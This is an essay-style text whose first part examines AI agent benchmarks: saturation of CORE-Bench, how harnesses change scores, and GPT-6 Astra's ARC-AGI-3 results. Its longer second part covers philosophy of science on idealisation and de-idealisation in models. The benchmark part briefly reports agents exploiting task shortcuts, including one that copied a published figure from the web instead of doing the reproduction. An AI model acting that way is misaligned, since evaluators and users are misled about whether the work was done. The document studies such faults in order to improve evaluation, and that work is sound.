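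The researchers also removed five tasks late on, after finding errors in the logs of failed attempts. Removing broken tasks is reasonable, but evaluators who look for them only in failed attempts will miss faults that raise scores. They should also check a sample of successful attempts.

The scores are still evidence against the suspicion that agents had learned only the quirks of the original benchmark. An agent that depended on those quirks should have done much worse on papers from engineering and physics. But the tasks have the same form as the original ones, so the result does not extend to other kinds of research work.

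### What else a saturated test can measure

Nadgir and colleagues argue against "retire-and-replace", their term for the habit of replacing a benchmark with a harder one as soon as the top scores bunch together. They think only accuracy has saturated, and that the same tasks can still measure other things that matter to a user.

GPT-5.3-Codex at a medium reasoning setting and GPT-5.4 at a high one both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Counts of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, would not have reflected cost accurately for every agent, because providers charge different prices and some harnesses save money by reusing text the model has already processed.

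The researchers also tested reliability by running five agents five more times each and asking them afterwards how confident they were. On average, the agents succeeded in 93% of attempts but reported only 32.1% confidence. They were less confident when more of their commands had failed, although those failures had no connection with success. No agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than guessing would. A laboratory that wanted to check only the doubtful answers by hand therefore could not rely on the agents to identify them.

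The last measurement was the randomised experiment on whether an agent helps people reproduce papers. Five of the study's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, each attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without. They could search the web in every session but could not use AI in the unaided ones. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without, so the researchers could adjust for the paper's difficulty and the person's speed. Unaided sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8, which is wide but well above 1.

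In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything after the person started it. The time saved therefore came mostly from delegation rather than collaboration. The experiment also has serious limits. Participants knew which condition they were in and had an interest in the result. The papers had no independently verified answers, so the study measured speed but not accuracy. A person who hands over the whole job may also learn less about the paper.

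### Whether to retire a saturated test

The argument against retire-and-replace is strongest for a buyer choosing a product for work similar to the test tasks. If four agents can all do the job, the buyer needs to know which is cheapest and most dependable, and a harder benchmark would not help much. The argument largely fails for ranking the most capable models, and Nadgir and colleagues themselves accept that harder replacements may suit developers who want to compare accuracy.

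A saturated test is also less useful for the other measures. An agent that nearly always succeeds leaves few failures to study. The agents in the reliability test had a success rate of 93%, so each failed on average only about 14 times in 195 attempts, which is little evidence for judging whether its confidence predicts failure. Such an agent also can't be very inconsistent. If it has a 97% chance of success on every task, two attempts will have the same outcome about 94% of the time, compared with about 75% if its chance of success is 85%. The study's finding that more accurate agents are more consistent is therefore partly due to arithmetic. The cost figures are also limited, because the cheapest agent on tasks that all the agents can do may not be the cheapest on harder ones.

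CORE-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent can notice when a published result does not hold up, because it includes only papers whose results somebody had already reproduced. People who check published research don't have this assurance, and much of the value of their work lies in noticing such failures. An agent could score 100% on CORE-Bench and still be poor at this, and more measurements on the same tasks would not reveal the weakness.

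The randomised experiment had to use different papers, human participants and a different outcome, so it supports adding a second test more than keeping the first. Nadgir and colleagues are right that an evaluator should examine a saturated test before discarding it. They found 31 faulty tasks that way, and a harder version built by the same methods would probably have repeated many of the same mistakes.

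### The same model in different harnesses

GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks (94.9%) on CORE-Bench v1.1 with Codex CLI, a harness that OpenAI makes, but 20 (51.3%) with CORE-Agent, an open-source harness.

Agent behavior recorded in the logs explains much of the difference. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 got its answer by having a vision model look at a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. This worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but when the agent had abandoned the code, the answer was right only about half the time. Agents in CORE-Agent were also quicker to rewrite the paper's code instead of repairing it. Across all the harnesses, agents that made a targeted repair succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote the code.

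In one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist, so GPT-5.4 found an empty directory. It searched the web for the paper's published result instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, which faced a similar fault in the same harness, recreated the links and solved the task.

But CORE-Agent worked well for Opus 4.6, which solved all 39 tasks in it, the best result in the study, compared with 92.3% in Claude Code. A team that compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent would therefore have concluded that Opus 4.6 was far better, while a team that ran each model in its own developer's harness would have put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead.

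A model can also get the same score in two harnesses while solving different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, another open-source harness, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one harness. Any single run would have misled an agency that wanted to know what these models can do.

Agents in CORE-Agent had five hours per task and those in the other harnesses had 45 minutes, so a shorter time limit does not explain CORE-Agent's low score with GPT-5.4. A routine harness update can also change accuracy. With GPT-5.1, accuracy was about 40% higher in an older version of Codex CLI than in a newer one, where the agent ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text. An evaluator who records the harness's name without its version could mistake such a change for a change in the model.

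### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with a person. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring formula squares the ratio of the person's actions to the system's, so a system that takes ten times as many actions gets 1% for that level.

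ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own method of managing context, the text and earlier reasoning available to the model at each step. This method preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they still fit. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, at a cost of $19,000.

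Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had already met the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model's low scores were puzzling because it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an official score of 7.8%, and 38.3% when OpenAI ran the test with reasoning retained and long histories condensed. That is closer to a fivefold increase than the threefold one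 in OpenAI's title, which presumably uses a different starting score.

These results make it possible to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness, at least roughly:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. TNW admits that it did this too, without mentioning the change of harness. Astra, the newer model, scored 55 points higher than Sol in the Standard harness and about 62 points higher with OpenAI's context management. The second figure is less certain because OpenAI ran the test of Sol itself and Astra had almost reached the maximum score. By either calculation, a large part of the 92 points comes from the harness, but Astra is also much better than Sol.

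Which score to use depends on the purpose. A researcher tracking progress or comparing models from several companies will find the 62.7% more useful, since the Standard harness does not depend on one provider's features. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize restricts harnesses on its official leaderboard to measure the model's own intelligence rather than the ingenuity of people who build a system for the test. A software company planning to use Astra through OpenAI's service would learn more from the 99.9% if it intends to use the same features. An agency trying to rule out a capability should also look at the higher score, because it has to test the model at full strength.

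The Standard harness is still not perfectly neutral. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet effectively conceded that the official test had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. He would allow general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark. He accepts that settings may then differ between providers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This seems a sensible rule, although readers would have to look at more than one number.

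Chollet would not allow harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, and there is good evidence for this restriction. In an experiment described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This calls for similar caution because it is a vendor's claim about its own product. The most useful check would be an independent run on games that the harness's developers had never seen.

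### When a new harness is enough

Changing the harness takes far less work than writing a new benchmark because the tasks and the grader stay the same. But it changes the test conditions, so the evaluator has to rerun older systems before comparing new scores with old ones.

A new harness is enough when failures in the logs can be traced to the old one. Signs of this include lost notes, broken links to data, and agents that run out of time while doing the right thing. The new harness should also improve results on tasks that its developers did not use while building it, and it should resemble the setup in which people will use the system. A harness with a five-hour limit would be a poor guide for a company whose customers expect an answer in ten minutes.

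A better harness sometimes removes one problem and exposes another. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a later model is better, except through cost or the number of actions. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Scores in the Standard harness can still rise by 37 points, which is a good reason to keep reporting both scores.

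A new harness does not fix a wrong answer key, and it can make shortcuts a bigger problem, because an agent that gets further into a task has more chances to find them. The evaluator should therefore check the tasks and the grader again after any large improvement. The table below gives a first remedy for each common symptom.

| Symptom | Likely fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The best systems score near 100%, and the logs show honest work | The tasks are too easy for ranking | Keep the test for cost and reliability; write harder tasks if ranking is the purpose |
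| The best systems bunch well below 100% and fail the same tasks | Impossible tasks, a strict grader or a shared weakness | Have an expert try the tasks that no system solves |
| The lead changes from one run to the next | Too few tasks or too few runs | Repeat the runs, add tasks and compare results task by task |
| The grader rejects sound work | A wrong stored answer or a narrow rule | Correct it and regrade the saved answers |
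| Systems give right answers without doing the work | A shortcut in the task | Remove the shortcut or the task, then score again |
| The correct answer changes when a person reruns the task | Random results or different software versions | Fix the versions and the random seed, accept a range, or drop the task |
| A model scores far below what other evidence suggests | A harness that discards its reasoning or stops it too early | Rerun it with the settings its developer recommends |
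| One model scores very differently in two harnesses | A poor match between model and harness | Read the logs of the tasks where the outcomes differ; report both scores |
| A custom harness scores far above the standard one | Knowledge of the test built into the harness | Run it on tasks that its developers have not seen |
| The score is high and the logs are clean, but users see no benefit | The test omits part of the job | Run a small trial with users beside the test |

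## Removing simplifications one at a time

When a model goes wrong because it leaves something out, the obvious remedy is to put it back. Scientists often start with a simple model, add one complication and see how much the result changes. Philosophers of science call this de-idealisation. *Explaining with Models* (Jebeile and Kennedy, 2015) describes it as adding features that the model left out, correcting its mathematical approximations, or both. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about how often this is possible and whether it should always be the aim. Many of their examples come from physics, where physicists can often calculate how much difference a simplification makes.

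### McMullin's Galilean idealisation

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin gave the name "Galilean idealisation" to simplifications that a scientist makes to get started and can later undo. Galileo knew that air slows a falling stone, but first worked out how it would fall without air. McMullin, quoted in Bakshi's seminar notes *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (2022), credited Galileo with the insight that understanding a complex situation requires taking its causes separately and then combining them.

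A scientist can simplify either the situation or the model. McMullin calls simplifying the situation causal idealisation, as in an experiment that uses a smooth ball on a polished slope. He calls simplifying the model construct idealisation and divides it into two types. In formal idealisation, the scientist omits or distorts a feature to make the problem easier to solve, and can later put it back into the equations. In material idealisation, the scientist leaves a feature unspecified, such as the inside of the nucleus in early models of the atom, and further research has to fill it in.

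Bakshi includes an example from the philosopher John Norton that shows how a formal idealisation can be undone. If air resistance is proportional to speed, a stone's speed *v* changes at the rate *g* − *μv*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures the resistance. A stone dropped from rest then has the speed

*v* = *gt* − *gμt*²/2 + further terms

after a time *t*. The first term is the law for a vacuum, and the second is the first correction for air. With *g* = 9.8 metres per second squared and *μ* = 0.1 per second, the vacuum law gives a speed of 1.96 metres per second after a fifth of a second. The correction lowers this to 1.94, which is almost exactly right.

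Schindler explains in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style* that McMullin accepts a correction only if the original model suggests it. Air resistance is a natural addition to the vacuum law because anyone who uses the law knows that it ignores air. Taking 1% off every speed because the measurements came out 1% low would be ad hoc. McMullin also thought that if a model keeps improving as scientists restore what they had left out, it must have been roughly right about the real structure of what it describes. His favourite evidence was the Bohr atom.

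### Nowak's concretisation

The Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak had a similar view of science. According to Knuuttila and Morgan's *Deidealization* (2019), he thought that Galileo, Darwin and Marx all owed their success to idealisation. In his view, a scientist picks out the most important influences on something and states a law for an imaginary world without the others. The scientist then adds the others back one by one, which Nowak called concretisation.

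Suppose a quantity *F* depends mainly on *H* and slightly on *p* and *q*. The first law, *F* = *f*(*H*), holds only if *p* and *q* are both zero. The next law, *F* = *g*(*H*, *p*), no longer requires *p* to be zero, and a third would also include *q*. If the process works, each law gives the same value of *F* as the previous one when the variable it adds is zero.

There are usually too many minor influences to correct for one by one. Nowak says that after a few corrections, scientists normally turn to approximation, by removing all the remaining conditions at once and treating their joint effect as a deviation of at most some threshold, *ε*. A physicist who has corrected for air resistance on the falling stone might still have ignored the slight weakening of gravity with height and the buoyancy of the air. Over a fall of 100 metres, gravity changes by about 0.003%, and buoyancy reduces the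 pull on an ordinary stone by less than 0.05%. If an error of 0.1% is acceptable, the physicist can stop correcting.

This last step is riskier than the others because it covers influences that nobody has examined individually. Ten effects of 0.05% could add up to 0.5%, and the physicist may not know about all of them. The physicist therefore needs to check the threshold against measurements. If the prediction is wrong by more than *ε*, either the physicist has missed something large or the law itself is wrong.

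### The pressure of a gas

The ideal gas law, one of McMullin's own examples, is

*PV* = *nRT*

where *P* is the pressure of the gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount in moles, *T* the absolute temperature and *R* a constant. The law treats molecules as points that take up no space and exert no forces on each other. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, describe how the van der Waals equation relaxes both assumptions:

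(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

The constant *a* represents the strength of the attraction between molecules, which lowers the pressure by holding back molecules about to hit the wall. The constant *b* represents the space a mole of molecules takes up, which raises the pressure by leaving them less room to move. Each gas has its own values, and setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law again.

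Standard values for carbon dioxide are *a* = 3.592 litres² × atmospheres per mole² and *b* = 0.04267 litres per mole. For one mole at 300 K (about 27°C), *RT* is 24.62 litre-atmospheres, and the pressures in atmospheres are:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | With the size of the molecules | With size and attraction (van der Waals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 litres | 1.231 | 1.233 | 1.225 |
| 1 litre | 24.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

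The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation differ by about 0.5% in the larger container and 11% in the smaller one. The constants are the same in both cases, but crowded molecules attract each other more and take up a larger share of the space.

The refined equation is also useful to someone who would rather keep the simple one. When the volume is not too small, the ideal gas law has a fractional error of roughly (*b* − *a*/*RT*)/*V* for one mole. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, the size of this error is about 0.103/*V*, with *V* in litres. A user who can tolerate an error of 1% can therefore use the ideal gas law as long as each mole has at least 10.3 litres, which corresponds to a pressure of up to about 2.4 atmospheres. This limit can't be derived from the ideal gas law alone, so without a better equation the user would have to find it by experiment.

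The figure of 22.1 atmospheres is still a prediction, not the true pressure. The van der Waals equation treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, and Luo and Chua note that its numerical errors are well known. They prefer it to the ideal gas law because it is more accurate and predicts, at least qualitatively, that a gas can turn into a liquid. Each of its two constants represents something the ideal gas law had set to zero, and for a given gas the same two values have to work at every temperature and volume. This distinguishes them from the ad hoc corrections that McMullin rejects, even though they are chosen separately for each gas.

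### The Bohr atom

In 1913 Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as an electron circling a nucleus in one of a fixed set of orbits. The atom gives out light when the electron drops to a lower orbit, and this explains why hydrogen emits only certain colours. From quantities such as the electron's charge, Bohr calculated the Rydberg constant, which sets the scale of hydrogen's spectrum. His result was within 1% of the measured value, according to Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*

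The first refinement came within months. Alfred Fowler, who studied spectra, objected that Bohr's theory did not fit ionised helium, which has one electron like hydrogen but a heavier nucleus. Bohr replied that Fowler's calculation assumed an infinitely heavy nucleus, whereas a real nucleus moves slightly as the electron orbits. If both nuclei were infinitely heavy, the constant for ionised helium would be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen. Hydrogen's nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and helium's about 7,294 times, so the ratio is 4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294), or 4.0016. With this correction, theory and experiment agreed to five significant figures. The correction also meets McMullin's condition, because physicists already knew that the nucleus had a finite mass, and ordinary mechanics gave the size of the effect.

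Arnold Sommerfeld made a second refinement in 1916. Bohr had used Newton's mechanics, but the electron in hydrogen's lowest orbit moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light, so relativity changes its energy by a few parts in 100,000. Sommerfeld allowed for relativity and for elliptical orbits. His formula predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, where a good spectroscope shows that some lines are really several lines close together. Friedrich Paschen's measurements agreed with the formula. At low speeds, Sommerfeld's theory gives the same results as Bohr's.

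Physicists nevertheless abandoned the theory in the 1920s. Luo and Chua, drawing on the historian Helge Kragh, say a major reason was that it still disagreed with experiments after many rounds of refinement. Vickers adds that the theory did especially badly with atoms more complex than hydrogen. Sommerfeld also had to add ad hoc rules to account for the brightness of the spectral lines, and they did not work well.

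Refinement could not repair the orbit. Bohr and Sommerfeld corrected its centre, its shape and the electron's speed along it, but they kept the assumption that the electron follows a definite path. In quantum mechanics it does not, so a more accurate path would not have helped. Bohr also assumed that an electron in a permitted orbit gives out no light, although by the physics of the time a circling charge should radiate constantly. The model depended on this assumption, even though it looks like another convenient simplification. If the electron radiated, it would lose energy and spiral into the nucleus.

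Physicists still use Sommerfeld's formula for the fine structure, but they now derive it from quantum mechanics and the electron's spin, neither of which was in his theory. This is a serious problem for McMullin's argument that successful refinement shows that a model is roughly right about the real structure. Schindler concludes that the Bohr atom does not support the argument. Vickers thinks that some true part of Bohr's theory might explain its success with helium, but that almost certainly no true part could explain its success with the fine structure. The episode still supports the more modest claim that correcting known simplifications can greatly improve a model's predictions. Physicists still use the old theory as a first approximation for hydrogen.

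### Weisberg's three kinds of idealisation

McMullin and Nowak both assume that scientists would remove their simplifications if they could. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg argues that this is true of only one of three kinds of simplification, and each kind has different implications for adding detail.

Scientists who use Galilean idealisation simplify a problem because they cannot yet solve it in full. They should add detail as their mathematics, computers and data improve, with the ultimate goal of a complete representation. Sommerfeld treated Bohr's atom this way.

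In minimalist idealisation, modellers include only the main causes of whatever they want to explain. The Ising model, for example, represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. A physicist can use it to explain why a magnet loses its magnetism when heated. Adding the chemistry of iron might make the numbers more accurate, but it would not improve this explanation and could hide the cause. The philosopher Robert Batterman goes further and calls such improvements illusory.

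Scientists who use multiple-models idealisation keep several conflicting models of the same thing because no single model is accurate, general and easy to use at once. Weather forecasters, for instance, compare the results of models that simplify the atmosphere in different ways. Adding detail may improve one of these models for its job, but it does not make the others unnecessary, and it may make a model chosen for its speed too slow to be useful.

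A minimal model still has to be justified. Luo and Chua point out that most physicists at first thought the Ising model was irrelevant to real magnets. Physicists began to take it seriously in the 1960s, partly because of new measurements near the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. In experiments at the time, one number that describes how a fluid behaves near that point was about 4.2. Older models predicted 3, and the Ising model predicted 5.2, which was only slightly closer, but later refinements brought theory and measurement closer together.

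Weisberg's categories are also less separate than they sound. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, treats them as functions an idealisation can perform rather than kinds of idealisation. This seems right for the ideal gas law. An engineer who wants to know the pressure in a small cylinder of carbon dioxide should replace the law with a more accurate equation, but a teacher explaining why a gas resists being squeezed has no reason to.

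### Controllable and harmless idealisations

Lawrence Sklar, a philosopher of physics, calls an idealisation controllable if theory shows how, and by how much, conclusions about the simplified model will differ from what happens in the real system. He calls it uncontrollable if scientists do not know how to compensate for it.

Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call a model idealised when it describes some causes correctly but falsely assumes that others are absent. They consider this harmless if correcting the assumption would barely change the model's prediction. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* applies this idea to optimality models in biology, which describe the effects of natural selection. These models may ignore migration and drift, the random changes in how common a gene is. In a large, isolated population, including migration and drift would hardly change the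 prediction.

The carbon dioxide example shows that an idealisation can be harmless or controllable without being both, although Wayne's *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* treats "Galilean", "controllable" and "harmless" as different names for much the same thing. The ideal gas law is harmless for most purposes in the 20-litre container. In the 1-litre container, its 11% error is harmful but still controllable, because the user can calculate and correct it. Before van der Waals published his equation in 1873, the law was already harmless at low pressure, where its errors were small, but it was not yet controllable, because users did not have his way of calculating those errors.

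Whether an idealisation is harmless depends on the system and on how much error the user can accept, while whether it is controllable depends on what scientists currently know. If an idealisation is harmful but controllable, there is a good case for refining the model. If it is uncontrollable, the scientist needs measurements to learn how far wrong the model is.

Early calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, gave infinite answers, which physicists removed by a procedure called renormalisation. McMullin argued that a model which needs corrections without a theoretical justification is suspect, however well it predicts. Luo and Chua reply that the theory already had some justification because its predictions kept improving across many experiments, and that physicists found a theoretical explanation of the procedure in the 1970s. Their reply is convincing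 for conditions like those of the experiments, but McMullin's worry is harder to dismiss outside them, because past success does not show how quickly the error will grow.

### When stepwise refinement works

Stepwise refinement is useful only if the modeller needs a more accurate result and the missing feature affects that result. Mäki shows that a modeller's intention is easy to mistake. An economist who assumes that a country has no foreign trade may mean that trade has a negligible effect, that the model applies only to countries with almost no trade, that the assumption makes the mathematics easier, or that a later version of the model will drop the assumption. Only in the last case does the economist plan to add trade. If the effect of trade is negligible for the economist's purpose, adding it is wasted effort.

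The modeller also has to know what the model leaves out and be able to calculate or measure its effect. Bohr could correct for the moving nucleus at once because the mechanics was familiar. The two constants in van der Waals's equation differ from gas to gas, so using it requires data on the particular gas.

Modellers must also be able to change one assumption without upsetting the others. The van der Waals equation is unusually convenient because, for a given volume and temperature, its two corrections add up. In the 1-litre container, the size of the molecules raises the pressure by 1.1 atmospheres and their attraction lowers it by 3.6. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, doubts that models generally divide into accurate and inaccurate parts like this, and Knuuttila and Morgan argue that modellers can rarely just reverse their simplifications.

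Even when the corrections are separate, making only one of them can make a prediction worse. For a mole of gas in 1 litre at 300 K, allowing for the size of the molecules but not their attraction moves the predicted pressure from 24.6 to 25.7 atmospheres, further from the van der Waals figure of 22.1. At about 1,026 K the two effects almost cancel, so the ideal gas law is within 0.2% of the full equation, while correcting for size alone produces an error of more than 4%. A modeller who judged each correction by whether it improved the prediction on its own would reject the size correction, even though it is a necessary part of the better model.

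A first correction is also reliable only while it is small compared with the quantity it corrects. After 30 seconds, the vacuum law gives the falling stone a speed of 294 metres per second, compared with about 93 when air resistance is fully included. Subtracting only the first correction from 294 gives −147, which would mean the stone was flying upwards.

The hardest condition to check is whether the model's central idea is sound. Newton's first calculation of how fast the Moon's orbit turns gave only about half the observed rate, which made some people doubt his theory of gravity. Alexis Clairaut later carried the same calculation a step further and accounted for the difference. Physicists working on the Bohr atom had reason to hope for a similar result. According to Vickers, after 1916 most of them attributed small disagreements with Sommerfeld's formula to stray electric fields, experimental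 error or simplifications they had not yet removed. These explanations were sensible, but a model always has some simplifications left, so a modeller can keep blaming them for a long time.

If a model's central idea is sound, successive corrections should reduce the error, including on measurements that nobody used to choose them, and the model should extend to new cases without a special rule for each. These are better tests than the size of the remaining error. Sommerfeld's theory did well on the first test for hydrogen but failed the second when physicists applied it to atoms with more electrons.

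## Simplifications that cannot be removed separately

Setting the two constants in the van der Waals equation to zero gives the ideal gas law. Knuuttila and Morgan think philosophers have been too quick to generalise from such cases to the view that scientists can reverse idealisations. In their view, making a model more realistic usually means rebuilding part of it. Their examples come from economics, where there is seldom a deeper theory to show how large a correction should be.

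### Why there may be nothing to reverse

A modeller can reverse a simplification only if they can change that assumption without changing the others. Knuuttila and Morgan argue that this can't be done with many models, because early mathematical choices affect every part of them.

They also doubt that scientists begin with the full complexity of the world and strip it down, as the word "reversal" implies. Scientists often begin with something already simple. For example, researchers have borrowed the Ising model of a magnet to study peer pressure. These researchers did not arrive at the model's grid of arrows by deleting details from a complete account of a social group, so they have no list of deleted details to restore.

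Knuuttila and Morgan accept that replacing an average with a probability distribution may complicate a model only slightly. It is much harder to replace a person who knows everything with one who is partly ignorant, although both changes sound small.

### Recomposing, reformulating, concretising and situating

Knuuttila and Morgan divide de-idealisation into four processes, which modellers combine as needed. One of these, recomposing, means adding factors that the modeller had left out. Economists usually cover such factors with the phrase "other things being equal". Marcel Boumans, a philosopher of economics, separates the phrase into three assumptions: that some influences are absent, that others are too small to matter, and that others are present but constant.

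One example is the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to compare treatments. It counts a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. Suppose economists start by valuing a year with a painful hip at 0.7 for everyone, ignoring age and family circumstances. Adding age might show that people over 70 value it at 0.6 and younger people at 0.75. But if older people give lower values because more of them live alone, which makes the pain harder to bear, the effect of age will shrink once the economists add family circumstances. Influences that are small individually can also add up. If the model holds pain constant, the economists need data on how it changes from month to month before they can remove that simplification.

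Reformulating a model means changing its mathematics. For example, economists study saving with a model of two overlapping generations, workers and retired people. Adding children would make it more realistic but harder to solve. The form of the equations sometimes also determines whether one part of a model can be corrected separately. An economist can correct one market on its own if each step in the model only feeds into the next, but not if every market settles at the same moment. Many economists believe that people plan and act step by step, but they have had to write the model in the simultaneous form because their data are totals for the whole economy at wide intervals.

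In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an ideal "economic man" with perfect knowledge and foresight. He later remarked that this man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence, because someone who knows everything has nothing to work out. Knight also divided ignorance into risk, where people can at least assign probabilities, and genuine uncertainty, where they can't. A realistic version of economic man, with some of his knowledge removed, would therefore have to be able to reason, which is a far bigger change than making his forecasts less accurate.

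Situating means fitting a model to a particular place or use. Before 1900, economists had drawn different versions of the supply-and-demand diagram for racehorses, which few people buy or sell, and for fish, which spoil. When they applied the diagram to labour, they needed a new concept, voluntary unemployment, which treats people without jobs as having chosen leisure. The version for fish is no closer to the labour market than the original. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that no single de-idealisation will work everywhere. They add that field experiments on poverty often succeed in one place and fail in another, and that researchers may have to simplify a design again before using it elsewhere.

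These examples make a good case against the word "reversal". They are less useful for judging how often stepwise correction fails, because they come from one discipline and were chosen to show the difficulties.

### Rice's claim that models are distorted as wholes

Rice makes a stronger claim. Many philosophers defend idealised models by saying that the accurate parts do the work and the inaccurate parts distort only what doesn't matter. Rice finds three assumptions behind this defence:

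- The real system divides into features that matter to the result and features that don't.
- The model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, each making its own contribution.
- The accurate parts correspond to the features that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only the others.

He disputes the two assumptions about models but not the one about the real system. His main premise is that modellers often need their idealisations to use a piece of mathematics at all. If they drop the idealisation, the mathematics no longer applies, and no accurate part of the model is left.

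One of his cases is the Hardy-Weinberg rule in genetics. If a gene has two variants, with shares *p* and *q* of the population's gene copies, then in every later generation a share *p*² of individuals have two copies of the first variant, 2*pq* have one of each, and *q*² have two copies of the second. If *p* and *q* are both 50%, the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%. The rule assumes an infinitely large population that mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration. In any real population, chance alone changes how common the variants are, so the rule distorts something that matters. But the assumption of an infinite population can't be dropped, because the rule says only that the shares stay constant, and in a finite population they would not.

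Rice still thinks such models can explain things because of what physicists call universality. Systems made of very different parts sometimes behave alike on a large scale, as fluids and magnets do near their critical points. Likewise, many species have equal numbers of males and females, even though they inherit sex in different ways. If a model belongs to the same universality class as the real system, a scientist can use it to learn how one quantity depends on another, even though the model works quite differently inside.

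The Hardy-Weinberg rule is an awkward example for Rice, because biologists do have mathematics for finite populations. In the standard model of chance inheritance, the expected share of individuals with one copy of each variant falls by a fraction 1/(2*N*) per generation, where *N* is the population size. Starting from 50%, it drops to about 18% after 100 generations in a population of 50, but stays just under 50% in a population of 10,000. Rice is right that nobody could get this result by adding a term to *p*² + 2*pq* + *q*². Biologists needed different mathematics, which tracks probabilities instead of fixed shares, but they used it to find out how much the assumption of an infinite population matters at different population sizes.

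### Batterman's objection to adding detail

Batterman holds that a minimal model explains why very different things behave alike by showing which details are irrelevant. Once a physicist adds the particular properties of iron, the model no longer explains what iron has in common with a fluid. Knuuttila and Morgan quote his conclusion that such additions are "self-defeating". The argument does not apply to a physicist who only wants to predict the strength of one magnet.

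Batterman also argues that some idealisations are indispensable. When water boils, its properties change abruptly. In the mathematics of statistical physics, a truly abrupt change requires infinitely many particles, because the same quantities change smoothly in a finite system. Batterman infers that physicists need the infinite system to explain boiling in a real, finite one. Luo and Chua side with later work which found that a very large finite number of particles is enough. This seems the better view, since a smooth change can be too steep for any instrument to distinguish from a jump.

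Batterman's objection to the traditional defence of idealisation is harder to answer. According to that defence, scientists may use a false assumption because they will be able to remove it later. Batterman finds this paradoxical, since a physicist who relies on the model today is justifying it by a correction that nobody has made yet.

### Three partial checks

Luo and Chua agree that scientists can never restore everything a model leaves out, because nobody has a complete description of the world to compare it with. But they argue that scientists can still check idealisations. This requires only a description that is more realistic in the relevant respect, and some way to show that the model is close to it. A stick figure, for example, is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

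Some checks compare models within a family by varying a quantity that the simple model sets to zero or infinity, as with the two constants for a gas, to see whether the results converge on those of the simple model. This is the most exact check, but it often isn't available, because the assumption may not correspond to any single quantity or the results may jump instead of converging. For example, cosmologists can describe an expanding universe with a quantity called the cosmological constant, which is zero in flat space. As the constant shrinks to zero, the energy does not smoothly approach its value in flat space.

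Other checks compare different families of models, and Luo and Chua's main example is the black hole. Einstein's equations for gravity are so hard to solve that physicists first described black holes by assuming perfect symmetry, as in Schwarzschild's solution for a sphere surrounded by empty space. The solutions contained a horizon, which nothing inside can escape, and a singularity, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. Physicists long suspected that both came from the assumed symmetry, since matter falling inwards from all sides at once would pile up at a point, while a real star is lumpy. They had no practical way to relax the symmetry a little at a time.

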